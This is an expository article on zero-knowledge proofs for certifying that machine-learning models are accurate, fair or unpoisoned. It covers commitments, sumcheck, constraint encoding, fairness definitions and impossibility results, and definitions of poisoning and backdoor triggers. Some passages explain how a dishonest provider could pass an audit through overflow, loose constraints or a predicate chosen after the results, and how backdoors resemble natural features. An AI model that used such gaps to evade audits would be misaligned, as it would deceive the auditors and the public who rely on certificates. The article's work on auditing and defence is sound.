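# Cryptographic Proofs That a Model Is Unbiased or Unpoisoned: What They Can and Cannot Show

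## What a cryptographic proof about a model says

A cryptographic proof about a machine-learning model lets a company convince an outsider that an exact statement about the model is true without revealing the model. Researchers have built such proofs for error rates, fairness measures, resistance to small changes in the input, and how a model was trained from its data. The field is called zero-knowledge machine learning, after the kind of proof it uses. The provider is the company that owns the model and wants to prove something about it, and the auditor is the party that checks the proof.

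*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants evidence that the model is accurate and fair. The insurer could hand over the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. But the weights are a trade secret, and anyone who has them may be able to extract facts about the customers whose records were used in training. The insurer could instead report a score, but the auditor would have to trust that it was true. Or the auditor could send in test claims and grade the answers, but couldn't verify that the insurer was still using the same model on customers a month later. Two cryptographic tools, used together, address these problems.

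### Commitments

A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. To commit to the weights m, the provider draws a random number ρ, computes com = Commit(m; ρ) and publishes com. In the simplest schemes, Commit hashes m and ρ together.

A commitment has to be hiding, which means that com reveals nothing about m. Without the random number ρ, if a model had only two weights, each a whole number from −9 to 9, an auditor could hash all 361 possible pairs and see which one matched. A commitment also has to be binding, which means that the provider cannot feasibly find different weights that produce the same com. Binding stops the insurer from passing the audit with one model and deciding claims with another, provided that each later decision comes with its own proof that the committed model produced it.

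A commitment by itself is no evidence of quality. The insurer can commit to a dreadful model, or to random numbers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a public statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the provider is the prover and the auditor is the verifier. Cryptographers call the private evidence behind the statement the witness. For the insurer, the witness consists of the weights and the random number ρ. Such a proof needs three properties.

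Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the auditor accepts.

Soundness means that the auditor accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, whatever a cheating provider does. Most practical systems give a slightly weaker guarantee, in which proofs of false statements may exist but take an infeasible amount of computing power to find. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, reserves the word "argument" for these systems. Proofs about committed models also need a stronger form of soundness, called knowledge soundness. A hash function maps a huge number of inputs to a much smaller number of outputs, so for almost any fingerprint there probably exists some set of weights that matches it and scores well. Proving that such weights exist would therefore show almost nothing, so the provider has to prove that it has them.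 The formal definition requires an extractor, an efficient algorithm with access to the prover's program that recovers a valid witness about as often as the prover gets the auditor to accept.

Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns only that the statement holds. The definition again uses an imaginary algorithm, called a simulator, which never sees the weights but produces transcripts that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. Since the auditor could run the simulator alone, the auditor learns nothing else from a real transcript.

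These ideas date from the 1980s. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) defined zero-knowledge proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that, if secure encryption exists, every statement whose evidence a computer can check quickly has a zero-knowledge proof. Applications to machine learning came much later. In 2017, SafetyNets let a client check a neural network's predictions but gave no privacy, according to *VeriLoRA* (2025). In 2020, zkDT let the owner of a decision tree prove its accuracy on public data while keeping the tree secret, as Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*. The systems that Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) review in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* extend to language models with 13 billion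 parameters and more, though producing a proof still takes far longer than the computation it covers.

### From a model to arithmetic

Proof systems of this kind handle equations over a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided. The standard example is the whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 101, for instance, 60 + 50 = 9. So before proving anything, the provider has to rewrite the model as a long list of these equations, called constraints.

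Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which are awkward to handle in a cryptographic proof. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) lists the extra machinery they require and describes the usual solution, quantization, which multiplies each number by a scaling factor and rounds the result. With a factor of 100, a weight of 0.374 becomes 37. The proof then covers the rounded model, which is slightly different from the insurer's model if its claims department runs the unrounded version.

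Most of the remaining work is matrix multiplication. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms, and the sumcheck protocol lets an auditor verify a sum without adding up the terms. Thaler gives a small example. Let g(X₁, X₂, X₃) = 2X₁³ + X₁X₃ + X₂X₃, and suppose the provider claims that the values of g at the eight points where every variable is 0 or 1 add up to 12.

1. The provider sums over X₂ and X₃ only and sends the result, 8X₁³ + 2X₁ + 1. The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1 (1 and 11) add up to 12, then picks a random number, say 2, and evaluates the polynomial there: 69.
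2. The provider must now show that the remaining sum, with X₁ set to 2, is 69. It sends 34 + X₂. The auditor checks that 34 + 35 = 69, picks 3, and gets 37.
3. The provider sends 16 + 5X₃. The auditor checks that 16 + 21 = 37, picks 6, and gets 46.
4. The auditor computes g(2, 3, 6) directly. It is 46, and the auditor accepts.

A provider who lied about the 12 would have to send a wrong polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the auditor's random choice almost always exposes the lie. The chance that the lie goes undetected is at most vd/|F|, where v is the number of variables, d is the highest degree in any one of them and |F| is the size of the field. In this example the bound is 9/|F|, which is about 9 per cent in a field of 101 elements and negligible in the fields that practical systems often use, which have at least 2¹²⁸ elements.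 The saving grows with the size of the sum, since a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes only n rounds.

When the model is secret, the auditor cannot carry out step 4 alone because g contains the weights, so the auditor relies on the provider's commitment. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) encodes each matrix as a polynomial and commits to the polynomial. The provider can later reveal the polynomial's value at a single point, with a proof that the value is right. Masking with random values keeps the revealed value and its proof from leaking anything about the weights.

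Functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. According to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), doing so often accounts for most of the proving work. A system can instead use a lookup argument, in which the two sides agree on a table of every permitted input with its output, and the provider proves that each pair in the hidden computation appears in the table. A table that holds only the numbers from 0 to r can also be used to prove that a hidden number lies in that range.

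In sumcheck, the auditor contributes only random numbers, so most deployed systems replace the auditor with a hash function (the Fiat–Shamir transform) and get a proof that anyone can check later. This replacement has a theoretical weakness. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) built special circuits for which a widely studied protocol of this family accepts false statements. A post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), calls the situations "highly contrived", which seems fair. Still, the attack depends on how the circuit is written, which is a reason for the auditor to control the circuit.

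### A model with two weights

Suppose the insurer's model has two secret weights, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for a claim with features x₁ and x₂, and approves the claim if the score is zero or more. The auditor supplies three past claims, each with the decision that experts consider right.

| Claim | x₁ | x₂ | Right decision | Score (secret) | Model's decision (secret) |
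|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | approve | 5 | approve |
| B | 1 | 4 | deny | −2 | deny |
| C | 2 | 3 | deny | 1 | approve |

The model gets claim C wrong. The auditor will tolerate one error, so the exact statement that the insurer proves is this:

> The provider knows whole numbers w₁ and w₂ between −9 and 9, and a random number ρ, such that Commit(w₁, w₂; ρ) equals the published fingerprint, and the rule "approve if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ 0" gives the wrong decision on at most one of the claims A, B and C.

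The constraints follow the order that Peng and colleagues set out for any test of this kind: recompute the fingerprint from the hidden weights and compare it with the public one, then run the model on the test cases, and finally compare the result with the threshold. Let the field be the whole numbers modulo 101. Each claim gets a score s and a decision bit b, which is 1 for approve and 0 for deny. The constraint b(1 − b) = 0 restricts b to those two values.

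A field has no negative numbers, so the test "s ≥ 0" relies on a convention. Modulo 101, the numbers 51 to 100 stand for −50 to −1, so a score of −2 is written as 99. The provider computes (2b − 1)s + (b − 1), which equals s when b is 1 and −s − 1 when b is 0, and uses a lookup to prove that the result is in a table of the numbers 0 to 49. Only the correct value of b gives a result in the table. If y is the right decision, then b + y − 2by is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The last constraint is E(E − 1) = 0, where E is the total of these values over the three claims, and it holds only when E is 0 or 1.

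The auditor learns that the committed model makes at most one error on these claims, but not whether it makes one or, if it does, on which claim.

### Soundness covers the predicate as written

The yes-or-no condition that a proof establishes is its predicate, and the predicate in the example needs the clause "between −9 and 9". Without it, the insurer can commit to the weights 40 and 0. In ordinary arithmetic the scores are 120, 40 and 80, so the model approves all three claims and makes two errors. Modulo 101 the scores are 19, 40 and 80, and 80 stands for −21. The constraints therefore count claim C as a denial, E comes out as 1, and the auditor accepts. The cryptography has not failed, but the auditor has mistaken a true statement about arithmetic modulo 101 for a statement about claims. Thaler warns that this kind of overflow comes up often when finite fields are used to represent whole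 numbers.

*zkFuzz* (2025) calls such a set of constraints under-constrained, meaning it is too loose for the computation it should represent. The developer is responsible for making the constraints match the computation, but the developer's tools can also introduce mismatches. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 13 bugs in four toolchains that translate programs into constraints. Seven affected soundness, and the toolchains' developers have fixed six of those. One bug left out the constraints that should have followed a return statement, an omission nobody would notice by reading the original program.

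Luck and colleagues write a certificate's predicate as a function f of the hidden model, the hidden training data and the public audit set, which contains the cases on which the auditor measures a property. Many predicates use only one or two of these inputs, so the first thing to ask about any certificate is which ones its predicate uses.

Some proofs establish facts only about a model's **outputs on given cases**. The two-weight example is of this kind, and so is any proof that the error rate on an audit set is at most some threshold t, or that two groups' approval rates on it differ by at most t. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes such proofs for banks' fair-lending figures. They establish nothing about other cases. For example, weights of 1 and −1 would also satisfy the insurer's statement, with no errors. But the model would approve a fourth claim with features 4 and 6 if its weights were 2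 and −1 (a score of 2), and deny it if they were 1 and −1 (a score of −2). An auditor cannot tell from the proof whether the model will approve or deny that claim.

A proof about the weights themselves can cover every input in a region, which no list of test outputs could do. Zhong and colleagues prove local robustness, meaning that every input within a distance ε of a public input x₀ gets the same classification as x₀. The proof uses bounds that the provider computes from the hidden weights. In the toy model, if each feature of claim A can move by at most 1, the score can fall by at most |w₁| + |w₂| = 3, from 5 to 2, so the decision stays "approve". The guarantee holds only around claim A, so a different customer's claim needs a new proof.

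**Training history.** Here the predicate is h = Train(S), meaning that a stated procedure produces the committed model h from the committed data S. *ZKBoost* (2026) proves this for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Such a proof rules out weights that the provider set by hand. It does not show that the model is good, since honest training on bad data gives a bad model. Auditors can ask the provider to prove more in the same proof. For example, the system described in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) also proves statistical properties of the training data.

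A system's name is an unreliable guide to which kind it is. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has "proof of training" in its title, but Xia and colleagues classify it as certifying that a committed language model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. This is a useful guarantee about outputs, and its soundness rules out uncommitted weights, a changed architecture or an invented score.

### Two different adversaries

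Talk of "poisoned" models conflates two kinds of attacker. One is an outsider who slips crafted records into an honest insurer's data, perhaps by filing fake claims. The insurer is then the victim and wants an accurate model. The other is the insurer itself, which knows its model is bad and wants to pass the audit anyway. In that case, the auditor has to defend against the insurer.

Luck and colleagues stress that a dishonest provider is much stronger than an outside attacker. Research on poisoning usually assumes that the outsider contributes no more data than the clean set contains. A dishonest provider can make up all of the data, change any label or feature, or skip training and write the weights directly. The defender is also worse off, because an auditor may look at neither the model nor the data.

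The tools in this section mostly guard against the dishonest provider. Commitments prevent the provider from swapping the model after the audit, a proof about outputs prevents it from inventing a score, and a proof of training prevents it from writing the weights by hand. These tools do very little against the outsider. An honest insurer with poisoned records will commit to the poisoned model in good faith, and its proof of training will pass because every training step was carried out correctly. A proof about outputs helps only if the damage shows on the audit set, which a competent poisoner will try to prevent.

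Defence against the outsider has to begin with the data. One approach is to authenticate where each record came from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can show that data came from a particular source but not that it is correct, and that trusted sources can carry manipulated content. Another approach is to filter out suspicious records before training. An honest provider has good reason to do this, but a dishonest one can skip it unless the proof of training covers the filtering step. Even then, the provider can pick data that gets through the filter.

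A certificate may also rely on the assumption that one of these problems does not arise. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) deals with a provider and an auditor who distrust each other, yet it treats the training data as already authenticated and excludes forged data from its threat model. Its guarantee would not cover an insurer that invented its training records, even if the proof were sound.

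## Turning "unbiased", "accurate" and "not poisoned" into a checkable condition

Before a provider can prove that a model is accurate, unbiased or not poisoned, someone has to replace the word with an exact condition, like the one in the insurer's statement about claims A, B and C. Several conditions could replace each word, and the same model often meets one and fails another.

### Accuracy

A model h has the error rate

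> err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y],

where x is a case drawn from the population (the distribution of cases the model meets in use) and y is the right answer for x. A proof about an audit set replaces this probability with a count of errors, and how large the set must be before the count is a good guide to the probability is a question of sampling.

The formula doesn't specify where y comes from. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) discusses tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The outcome these tools predict is a future arrest, so a crime the police never hear of isn't counted. The insurer has a similar problem if it takes its labels from its claims department's past decisions. A low error rate then shows that the model reproduces those decisions well, including any habit of rejecting valid claims from one part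 of town.

Experts also disagree, especially about whether an answer is harmful or culturally appropriate. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) works out how much disagreement a proof can allow. The provider states an error rate, measured with its own experts' labels, and the auditor rechecks some cases with different experts. The auditor has to accept if the stated rate is off by at most a small tolerance, and has to reject if it is off by more than a larger one. The difference between the two tolerances is g. If the labels are yes-or-no and the two panels disagree on at most a fraction ρ of cases, a proof is possible when g is greater than 2ρ and impossible when g is less than 2ρ, however much work the two sides do.

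For example, suppose the auditor's panel would find 30 errors in 1,000 decisions, and the two panels disagree on at most 30 of those decisions. The provider's panel might then find 60 errors or none. The auditor can consult only its own panel, so it cannot tell an error rate of zero from one of 6 per cent, however many questions it asks. The problem can be worse with graded scores. If both panels rate answers from 0 to 1 and their ratings always fall within 0.1 of each other, g must be above 0.2.

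An auditor can avoid this by writing the labels into the statement, as in the three-claim example, so that the two sides cannot disagree about whether the proof is valid. Another panel might still have labelled some of the cases differently, and the certified number would then have been different.

### Formulas for bias

Let A be the claimant's group, either 0 or 1. Let Y be 1 if the claim should be approved, and let Ŷ be 1 if the model approves it. Pr[E | C] is the probability of E among cases where C holds.

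The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, and the usual predicate puts a ceiling τ on it:

> |Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 0] − Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 1]| ≤ τ.

If the model approves 300 of 400 claims in group 0 and 70 of 100 in group 1, the gap is 0.05. Couteau and colleagues give a form of the test that avoids division, which is awkward in a proof system. For these numbers, the test is |300 × 100 − 70 × 400| ≤ τ × 400 × 100, which holds when τ is at least 0.05.

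Demographic parity ignores Y. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O'Shaughnessy et al., 2026) describes a lender that approves equal proportions of applicants from two groups, but picks the most creditworthy from one and the least creditworthy from the other. The gap is zero, and the lender can later cite the second group's defaults as a reason to discriminate. A model that makes no mistakes can also fail this measure. If 80 per cent of one group's claims are valid and 60 per cent of the other's are, its gap is 20 percentage points.

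Equalized odds brings Y back in. It requires

> Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y], for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Valid claims then have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do invalid ones. The perfect model meets this condition, but so does a model that copies the decisions of a prejudiced claims department, if that department also supplied the labels.

Calibration applies to models that output a score S, which is meant to be the probability that Y is 1. In the version that Kleinberg and colleagues use, it requires

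> Pr[Y = 1 | S = s, A = a] = s, for every score s and both groups a.

In other words, 70 per cent of the claims that score 0.7 should turn out valid in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only that the percentage be the same in both groups. She also defines predictive parity, a counterpart for yes-or-no decisions, under which a positive decision is right equally often in both groups.

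Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. It requires that similar people receive similar decisions:

> D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′), for all people x and x′.

Here M(x) is the model's output for x, d measures how different two people are, D measures how different two outputs are, and L is a constant. The condition's meaning depends almost entirely on d, which people have to choose because no theorem determines it. For example, they must decide whether two claimants with the same injury but different jobs are similar.

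Rathi and colleagues use a simpler rule, which requires the same decision for any two clients whose non-sensitive features are within a distance ε of each other. They check it only for pairs of clients who actually sent queries, though 10,000 clients still make about 50 million pairs. If the rule covered every possible applicant, the model would have to give almost any two people the same decision, because a long enough chain of applicants, each within ε of the next, can connect them.

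They also test a condition they call counterfactual fairness, in which changing only the sensitive attribute must not change the decision. Checking this takes one comparison per client, but the provider must also run the model on an invented twin of each client. A model that never receives the sensitive attribute passes automatically, even if it can be inferred from postcodes. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes married couples who noticed that Apple's credit card gave the wives much lower limits than the husbands. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. A zero-knowledge proof of the twin condition could confirm that reply without addressing the couples' complaint. Anthis and colleagues also discuss a stricter version, which compares the model's decision with the one the same person would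 have received had they been of the other sex. Their job, income and medical history might then have been different too, so checking this version requires a causal model of what determines those things.

### Why a model cannot pass every test

A public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, showed that these definitions can conflict. ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings were correct, and that some imbalance of this kind was unavoidable when the two groups reoffended at different rates.

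Her argument needs four quantities for each group. In this setting a "positive" is a high-risk rating, so it is the unfavourable decision. The base rate p is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk ratings that prove right. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. They are tied together by

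> FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

This follows from counting. Suppose the tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in each of two groups of 2,000 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reoffenders | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 700 | 280 |
| Non-reoffenders | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 175 | 70 |
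| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

A PPV of 0.8 means one wrong high-risk rating for every four right ones, which gives 175 wrong ratings in group 1 and 70 in group 2. People who would not go on to offend are therefore four times as likely to be wrongly rated high-risk in group 1 as in group 2. The designer could equalise the false-positive rates by wrongly rating 280 people in group 2 as high-risk instead of 70, but high-risk ratings in that group would then be right only half the time, compared with 80 per cent in group 1.

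In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. If PPV and FNR were equal across the groups, the formula would give a false-positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. They require scores to be calibrated in each group. They also require the average score of people who turn out positive to be the same in both groups, and likewise for people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

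The theorem follows from a few lines of algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p. If positives average u and negatives average v, then p = pu + (1 − p)v, which rearranges to p(1 − u) = (1 − p)v. If u and v are the same in both groups and u is below 1, then p/(1 − p) equals v/(1 − u) in both, so the base rates match. If u is 1, then v must be 0, which is perfect prediction. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that satisfying the conditions approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction.

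The choice of predicate therefore matters as much as the proof in a certificate. Northpointe could have given a sound zero-knowledge proof that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity without addressing ProPublica's complaint. A provider who can choose the definition after seeing the results can usually find one that the model satisfies.

### Groups within groups

After choosing a formula, the auditor still has to specify which groups it covers. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population divided evenly by race and, independently, by sex. A model approves every black man and every white woman, and nobody else. It approves half of each race and half of each sex, so it has no demographic parity gap by race or by sex, even though it rejects every black woman and every white man.

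Kearns and colleagues found similar violations outside contrived models, when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common techniques for making models fair often fixed the gaps on single attributes but left large gaps on combinations of attributes.

Nor can the auditor insist on fairness to every conceivable subgroup. Any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the subgroup made up of the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a family of subgroups in advance, such as all combinations of listed attributes, and require for each one that

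> (share of the population in the subgroup) × |subgroup's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ.

In the example, black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 0, compared with 0.5 overall, so the left side is 0.125. Weighting by group size stops a handful of people from deciding the result, but it also means the condition can hold even when very small groups are treated severely.

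The main obstacle to checking this is computation, not data. With d yes-or-no attributes there are at least 2ᵈ combinations, but the number of cases needed to estimate all their rates grows only in proportion to d. A subgroup whose members do unusually badly gives a rule for predicting the model's decisions from protected attributes, so finding the worst-treated subgroup is a learning problem. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance without assuming that any rule predicts perfectly. That problem is hard in the worst case, even when the rules are simple combinations of attributes.

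People can train useful models despite worst-case hardness, and audits can still be useful too. Kearns and colleagues both audited and trained models on a data set about crime in American communities, using ordinary regression to search for mistreated subgroups defined by weighted sums of 18 protected attributes. If such a search finds a mistreated subgroup, the provider or the auditor can name it and anyone can check the numbers. If it finds none, a cryptographic proof can establish that the provider ran the search correctly, but not that no such subgroup exists.

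### What the law counts as bias

Laws also differ, so they don't give an auditor a single definition. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. It requires an independent audit that reports impact ratios, meaning each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. The groups include combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, so the audit would catch the model that approves only black men and white women. The law sets no minimum ratio.

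A condition on the ratio of two groups' approval rates is different from a condition on the gap between them. Approval rates of 10 and 5 per cent have the same 5-point gap as rates of 90 and 85 per cent, but the ratio is 0.5 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. Couteau and colleagues use the same two measures to argue that choosing how to measure distance from parity is a normative decision, which their mathematics does not settle.

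The European Union's Race Equality Directive, adopted in 2000, defines indirect discrimination without a formula. A neutral-looking practice qualifies if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A zero-knowledge proof could give a court reliable approval rates from a secret model, but the court would still have to decide whether the disadvantage was justified, and it might need to see how the model works to do so.

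### Models with no fixed task

The models discussed so far each do one job. Large language models produce text in response to almost any request, so they have no fixed population, no standard decision and often no single right answer. Anthis and colleagues argue that no general guarantee of fairness is available for these models, even on one nontrivial measure.

They find a problem with each definition in turn. Hiding sensitive attributes from the model is impossible, because ordinary text is full of them and models can infer an author's age, location or gender from the writing. Group measures need a target population, which a corpus of text does not define. They also cite an earlier theorem that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be applied to. Individual fairness needs a measure of similarity that works for loan applications, medical questions and love letters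 alike. The attributes to ignore also change from task to task: gender should not affect a loan decision, while pregnancy may be essential to a medical one. Finally, two models that are each fair can form an unfair system when one takes the other's output as input.

This argument is conceptual and practical. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop it mathematically and that someone may invent a definition to which it does not apply. Still, it seems persuasive against any certificate with the unqualified claim "this language model is unbiased".

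This argument has much less force against narrow claims, and Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluation in specific contexts. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called LLMCert-B. The system starts from a stated distribution of prompt sets, where the prompts within a set differ by demographic group. It samples from the distribution and computes high-confidence bounds on the probability that the model's responses are unbiased. An earlier version, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), calls checking every input "futile", since an attacker can always find a few prompts that produce biased answers. Such a certificate is statistical, not cryptographic, but its claim is specific enough for a provider to prove things about it.

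Someone has to write the distribution down exactly. A medical example in *Lumos* (2025), another certification framework, shows how much detail this takes. The specification draws a drug at random from a database, then a disease the drug treats and another for which it is unsafe. The model must pick the drug that fits both descriptions from four shuffled options, only one of which fits. The database supplies the right answer.

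A checkable definition of bias must also specify when a model should treat people differently. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) presents about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details, each labelled for whether those details affect what a correct response must contain. The researchers developed the labelling policy with domain experts. A predicate that required the same answer for every pair would penalise a model for giving a pregnant patient different advice about a drug. A predicate that used the labels would avoid this, but the certificate would then depend on that labelling policy, and auditors with a different policy could reach a different result.

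### What "poisoned" could mean

Bias is a property of what a model does. "Poisoned" also describes how the model came to do it, and the term can be defined in several ways.

In everyday use, a training set is poisoned if somebody put records into it to make the model misbehave. This definition cannot serve as a predicate because it depends on intent, and a proof can use only the data. A clerk who mistypes an approval can leave exactly the same record as a fraudster who plants one.

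A definition based on origin is easier to check. The auditor might call a training set clean if every record carries a valid digital signature from an approved source, or if the set differs from a trusted earlier copy in at most k records. A provider can prove either condition without revealing the records. But a signature shows only where a record came from, and a training set would fail the second test if someone had corrected harmless typing errors in more than k records.

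The remaining option is to define poisoning by its effect. For general damage, the predicate could say that the model's error rate is at most τ higher than that of a model trained on clean data. This requires a clean version of the data, which the victim of a successful attack may not have. For a backdoor, the predicate has to mention the trigger. Let T be a change to a claim, such as adding a certain repair-shop code. The model is free of that backdoor if

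> Pr[h(T(x)) = approve] ≤ δ,

where x is a claim that ought to be denied and adding the code does not make it valid. When the auditor names T, this is an ordinary error rate on altered claims. The auditor usually does not know T, however, and cannot simply demand that the condition hold for every possible change. One possible change is to throw the claim away and substitute another that the model approves, so every model that approves anything would fail. The auditor has to restrict the triggers, for instance to changes in one field, just as Kearns and colleagues had to restrict the subgroups.

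A definition by effect also cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary fact about the data. Suppose 50 training claims contain the same repair shop's code and are all labeled "approve". The shop may be unusually honest, in which case the model has learned something useful, or a fraudster may have planted all 50 claims to create a trigger. If the records are identical in both cases, any detector that uses only the training set must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

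*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that, without assumptions about the structure of the clean data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. It finds that existing defences rely on such assumptions, often without stating them. The paper proposes its own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, and builds a detector with a guarantee that holds under it.

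A proof that a model is "not poisoned" therefore depends on an assumption. The provider can prove that a particular detector ran on the committed data and flagged nothing, but cannot prove the assumption in the same way, because it concerns what the data would have looked like without an attacker.

### The case against verification

All these choices happen before any cryptography starts. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that designers of verification schemes have not examined these choices enough. They say designers turn a governance problem into a computation by relying on shared assumptions that simplify the real situation, and commit systematic fallacies as a result. Dishonest companies can exploit the resulting loopholes, and the public ends up trusting a process that does not deserve it. They want the field to draw on other disciplines and to develop non-technical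 checks alongside the technical ones.

The COMPAS dispute illustrates the worry, because a company could have proved a true statement and still left the public with a false impression. Couteau and colleagues, citing this work, add that a provider can influence an evaluation through the training data, the evaluation data, the choice of metric and the settings of the procedure. A proof that the provider computed the result correctly does not guard against any of these.

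The best reply also comes from Couteau and colleagues, including Paris. They keep the simplifications but make them part of the claim. Their certificate covers one fixed model, one source of test cases and one evaluation rule, and changing any of them requires a new certificate. If a program generates the test cases, the certificate applies to generated cases and not automatically to real customers. The parties can also settle the rule and the model before using a public lottery draw to select the cases, so that the provider cannot tailor the model to the cases or pick cases that suit the model. Their analysis assumes that the provider does not change the model after seeing the cases, which a commitment can enforce.

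This answers much of the objection as it applies to the proof itself. An auditor who fixes the metric, the groups and the source of the labels before the provider commits to a model closes the most obvious loopholes. This does less to prevent misplaced trust, because few customers will read a predicate. If regulators let the provider choose the predicate and then label the result "certified fair", Paris, Moon and Guo will still be right, even if the proof is sound.

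## Proving a score on a fixed set of test cases

Once the auditor has fixed the metric, the groups and the source of the labels, the provider can prove its model's score on an audit set. The insurer's proof about claims A, B and C was a very small example. A real audit would use thousands of claims and count favourable decisions in each group as well as errors.

### The basic protocol

1. The auditor chooses the metric and the threshold, and the two sides agree on the constraints that compute them.
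2. The provider commits to the model before it sees the test cases, so that it cannot fit the model to them.
3. The auditor sends n cases. Case i has features xᵢ, a group aᵢ and a right decision yᵢ.
4. The provider runs the model on every case, records all the intermediate values and builds a proof that they satisfy the constraints.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the cases and the threshold.

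As in the three-claim example, bᵢ is 1 if the model's decision on case i is favourable, and the number of errors is E = Σ(bᵢ + yᵢ − 2bᵢyᵢ). Let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of cases in the two groups, and let k₀ and k₁ be the numbers of favourable decisions in each. The last constraints are

> E ≤ t · n and |k₀n₁ − k₁n₀| ≤ τ · n₀n₁,

for an error rate of at most t and a demographic parity gap of at most τ. Equalized odds needs the same counts twice, once for the cases that deserve approval and once for the rest. The constraints cover all n cases, so the provider cannot leave out the ones its model gets wrong.

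If the proof reveals only a pass or a fail, the weights, the scores and the individual decisions stay hidden, but repeated audits reveal more. An auditor could find the exact number of errors on 1,000 cases in about ten rounds by asking for proofs with different thresholds. It could also learn the decision on a single case by using an audit set that contains only that case. A provider that cares about secrecy should therefore limit how many audits it answers and how small the audit sets can be.

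*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) proposed checking a model's accuracy in this way. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) presented an early general scheme in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the auditor can check without exchanging messages with the provider. Their software converts any neural network saved in ONNX, a common file format, into constraints. The provider makes a separate proof for each test case. Each proof includes a public hash of the weights, so anyone can check that the same model handled every case.

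The provider can publish all the proofs together with the model's outputs, which takes little extra computation and lets anyone compute any metric. For example, if a provider advertises the overall accuracy of a facial recognition model, an outsider could use the outputs to discover that the model is much more accurate on white and male faces. But a competitor could also use the outputs to train a copy of the model. The provider can instead add a proof that checks all the others and reveals only the final score. This hides the outputs from competitors, but also from outsiders who could have used them to find bias. Both options reveal the model's general architecture.

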